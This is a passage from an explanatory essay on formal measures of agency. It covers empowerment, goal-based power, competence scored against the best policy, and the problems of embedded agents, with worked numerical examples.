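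| Send any of four codes | Two of the codes look the same | log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 bits |
| Send one code or stay silent | The code, but the link fails half the time | 0.32 bits |
| Send any of four codes | Nothing, because the link is dead | 0 bits |

To check the third row, suppose she sends the code with probability 0.4, which is the best choice. An echo then appears with probability 0.2, so the entropy of the display is 0.72 bits. The uncertainty about whether the echo will appear is 1 bit when she sends the code and zero when she stays silent, so it averages 0.4 bits. Subtracting this from 0.72 gives 0.32 bits.

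*Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) describes empowerment as a measure of possibility rather than reward. In this respect, it separates options from goals even more completely than the standard form does. But the choice of sensor determines which differences between actions count. In an example from Klyubin and colleagues, turning a page with the left hand and turning it with the right are the same action if the sensor registers only which page is visible, but different actions for someone who feels her hands move. By their definition, being able to make a particular neuron fire adds nothing to your empowerment if you never perceive the result, even if a neurosurgeon could observe it.

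A large number of options can also be worth very little. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, compare empowerment with a measure that includes goals. For each goal *g* that a person might have, let *C*(*g*) be the probability that she would achieve it if she pursued it. Her power is then

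> log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ

where the exponent ζ is at least 1, and larger values give more weight to goals she can achieve reliably. For example, suppose a crew might want the pump on or might want it off, and consider three control panels, with ζ = 2.

| Control panel | Empowerment | Chance of getting the pump setting they want | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| A working pump switch | 1 bit | 100% | log₂(1 + 1) = 1 |
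| A pump switch with its labels reversed | 1 bit | 0% if they trust the labels | log₂ 0 = −∞ |
| 1,024 colours of cabin light, with the pump left to chance | 10 bits | 50% | log₂(¼ + ¼) = −1 |

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that high power over a large set of distinct goals guarantees a certain amount of empowerment, but that high empowerment does not guarantee any power. The first result is easy to see when the goals exclude one another. If an agent could achieve any of *N* such goals by trying, her actions must be able to produce at least *N* distinguishable outcomes, so her empowerment is at least log₂ *N* bits. The second result counts against using empowerment as a general measure of what an agent can bring about. We can describe an agent's options without knowing her goals, but we can't tell how useful those options are to her.

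### Scoring an agent against the best policy

Judging an agent's competence also requires separating the agent from its situation. If the controller fails to warn the crew in time, that is not evidence that she is bad at her job.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, define competence in a way that allows for this. A *policy* is a rule that tells an agent what to do for each goal and each history of events. For each goal, they compare the agent's chance of success with that of the best possible policy:

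> P(success with the agent's policy) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(success with the best policy)

The agent's failure rate δ is 0 if it does as well as any policy could, and 1 if the definition guarantees nothing. When a goal is impossible, even the best policy has no chance of success, so every agent meets the condition with δ = 0 and the impossibility doesn't count as failure.

Ignorance does count toward the failure rate, because the best policy is the one that someone who already knew how the environment behaves would choose. That policy would send the right one of the 100 pump codes, so a controller who guesses has a failure rate of 99%. Thórisson, Bieger and colleagues (2016) had called for a similar division between the agent and its task in *Why Artificial Intelligence Needs a Task Theory*, with the laws of physics setting the highest precision that anyone could attain.

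Richens and colleagues needed a measure of competence because they wanted to prove that a competent agent must have a model of the world, meaning the probabilities with which each action changes each state into another. They assume that anyone studying the agent can give it different goals and observe its choices. Suppose it can succeed by completing either of two incompatible sequences of steps. A competent agent goes for the more likely one, so its choice is evidence of which one the environment makes easier. By varying the pairs of goals, one can work out the probability of each change. If the true probability is *P*, the error is at most

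> √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

where *n* is the greatest number of steps in the goals at which the agent is competent. For a change that happens half the time, an agent with δ = 0.1 and *n* = 201 reveals the probability to within about 0.05.

An agent that can pursue many different goals well must have a policy that contains accurate information about which actions lead to which outcomes, and so about its options. An agent that could pursue only one goal might get by with a fixed routine.

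The proof assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, given enough steps. This is false of much of the real world, where some changes, such as the loss of a manuscript, can't be undone. Even under this assumption, not every goal is achievable, because some have deadlines. Richens and colleagues include goals that the agent must reach in the next step, and the best possible chance of reaching them may be low or zero.

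Scoring an agent relative to the best policy is fair even when its goal is nearly impossible, but we can learn little about its competence from such a goal. If the best policy would succeed once in a million attempts, an agent with a 10% failure rate relative to that policy would succeed nine times in ten million, and it would take millions of trials to distinguish it from an agent that never succeeds.

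### When the agent is part of the world

All these theories draw a line between the agent and its environment. Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant argued in "Embedded Agency" (2018) that real agents have no such line. Someone playing a video game is separate from the game's world and affects it only by pressing buttons. A robot or a person is made of the same matter as everything else, and the world can change it without acting through its senses. Cartesian frames are partly a response to this problem, since they treat each division between agent and environment as one of many ways to describe the same world.

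One difficulty is that an agent inside the world may be able to reason about itself. Demski and Garrabrant discuss a program that must choose between a $5 note and a $10 note. The program has access to its own code and looks for proofs of what it would receive from each choice. Suppose it finds a proof that taking the $5 gives it $5 and taking the $10 gives it nothing, so it takes the $5. Doing so makes the proof's conclusion true, because in ordinary logic "if the program takes the $10, it gets nothing" is true whenever the program does not take the $10.

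Löb's theorem, a result about systems that can reason about their own proofs, implies that a proof of this kind exists. If the program finds such a proof first, it will choose the smaller note. The problem comes from the map from options to outcomes, which has to specify what would follow from an option the agent does not take. When the agent's behaviour follows from the rest of the world, ordinary logic gives no useful answer. Lewis's small miracles give philosophers an answer, but the program would need one it can compute.

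An embedded agent's goals are part of the world, so its actions can change them. Standard expected utility theory keeps the utility function fixed while the agent chooses. But a person in mourning might be offered a pill that would stop her wanting the dead person back. She has to decide whether to judge the result by what she wants now or by what she would want afterwards, and the expected utility formula includes no rule for choosing between them.

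Deliberation also happens in the world and takes time. The driver who could cover at most 250 metres in 10 seconds, starting and finishing at rest, can cover only about 203 metres if she spends the first second choosing a plan. Her options shrink while she compares them, but the standard form treats the comparison as taking no time.

Even identifying the agent can be difficult. Klyubin and colleagues model an agent as a loop in which a fixed sensor affects a fixed actuator, which affects the world and then the sensor again. Biehl argues that this kind of model is too restrictive because it represents the agent by the same set of variables at every moment. A glider in the Game of Life occupies different cells as it moves, and it might not have existed if the grid had started differently. Living things also replace the matter they are made of.

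A theory may separate goals from options, but it needs to justify doing so. A reasonable condition is that an agent's goals affect the outcome only through the agent's actions. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues assume this in their proof. If it holds, one can change the goal while keeping the actions and the rest of the world the same.

The flight controller meets this condition almost perfectly. She might press the key because she hopes for a miracle or because she wants to show the new recruit how late the message will be, but the same signal leaves the antenna and reaches Mars at minute 12. Kavka's puzzle breaks the condition because the billionaire pays for the intention to drink the toxin, not for drinking it. A small robot could also break it if its memory and motor shared a battery, since storing a more complicated goal would leave less power for movement.
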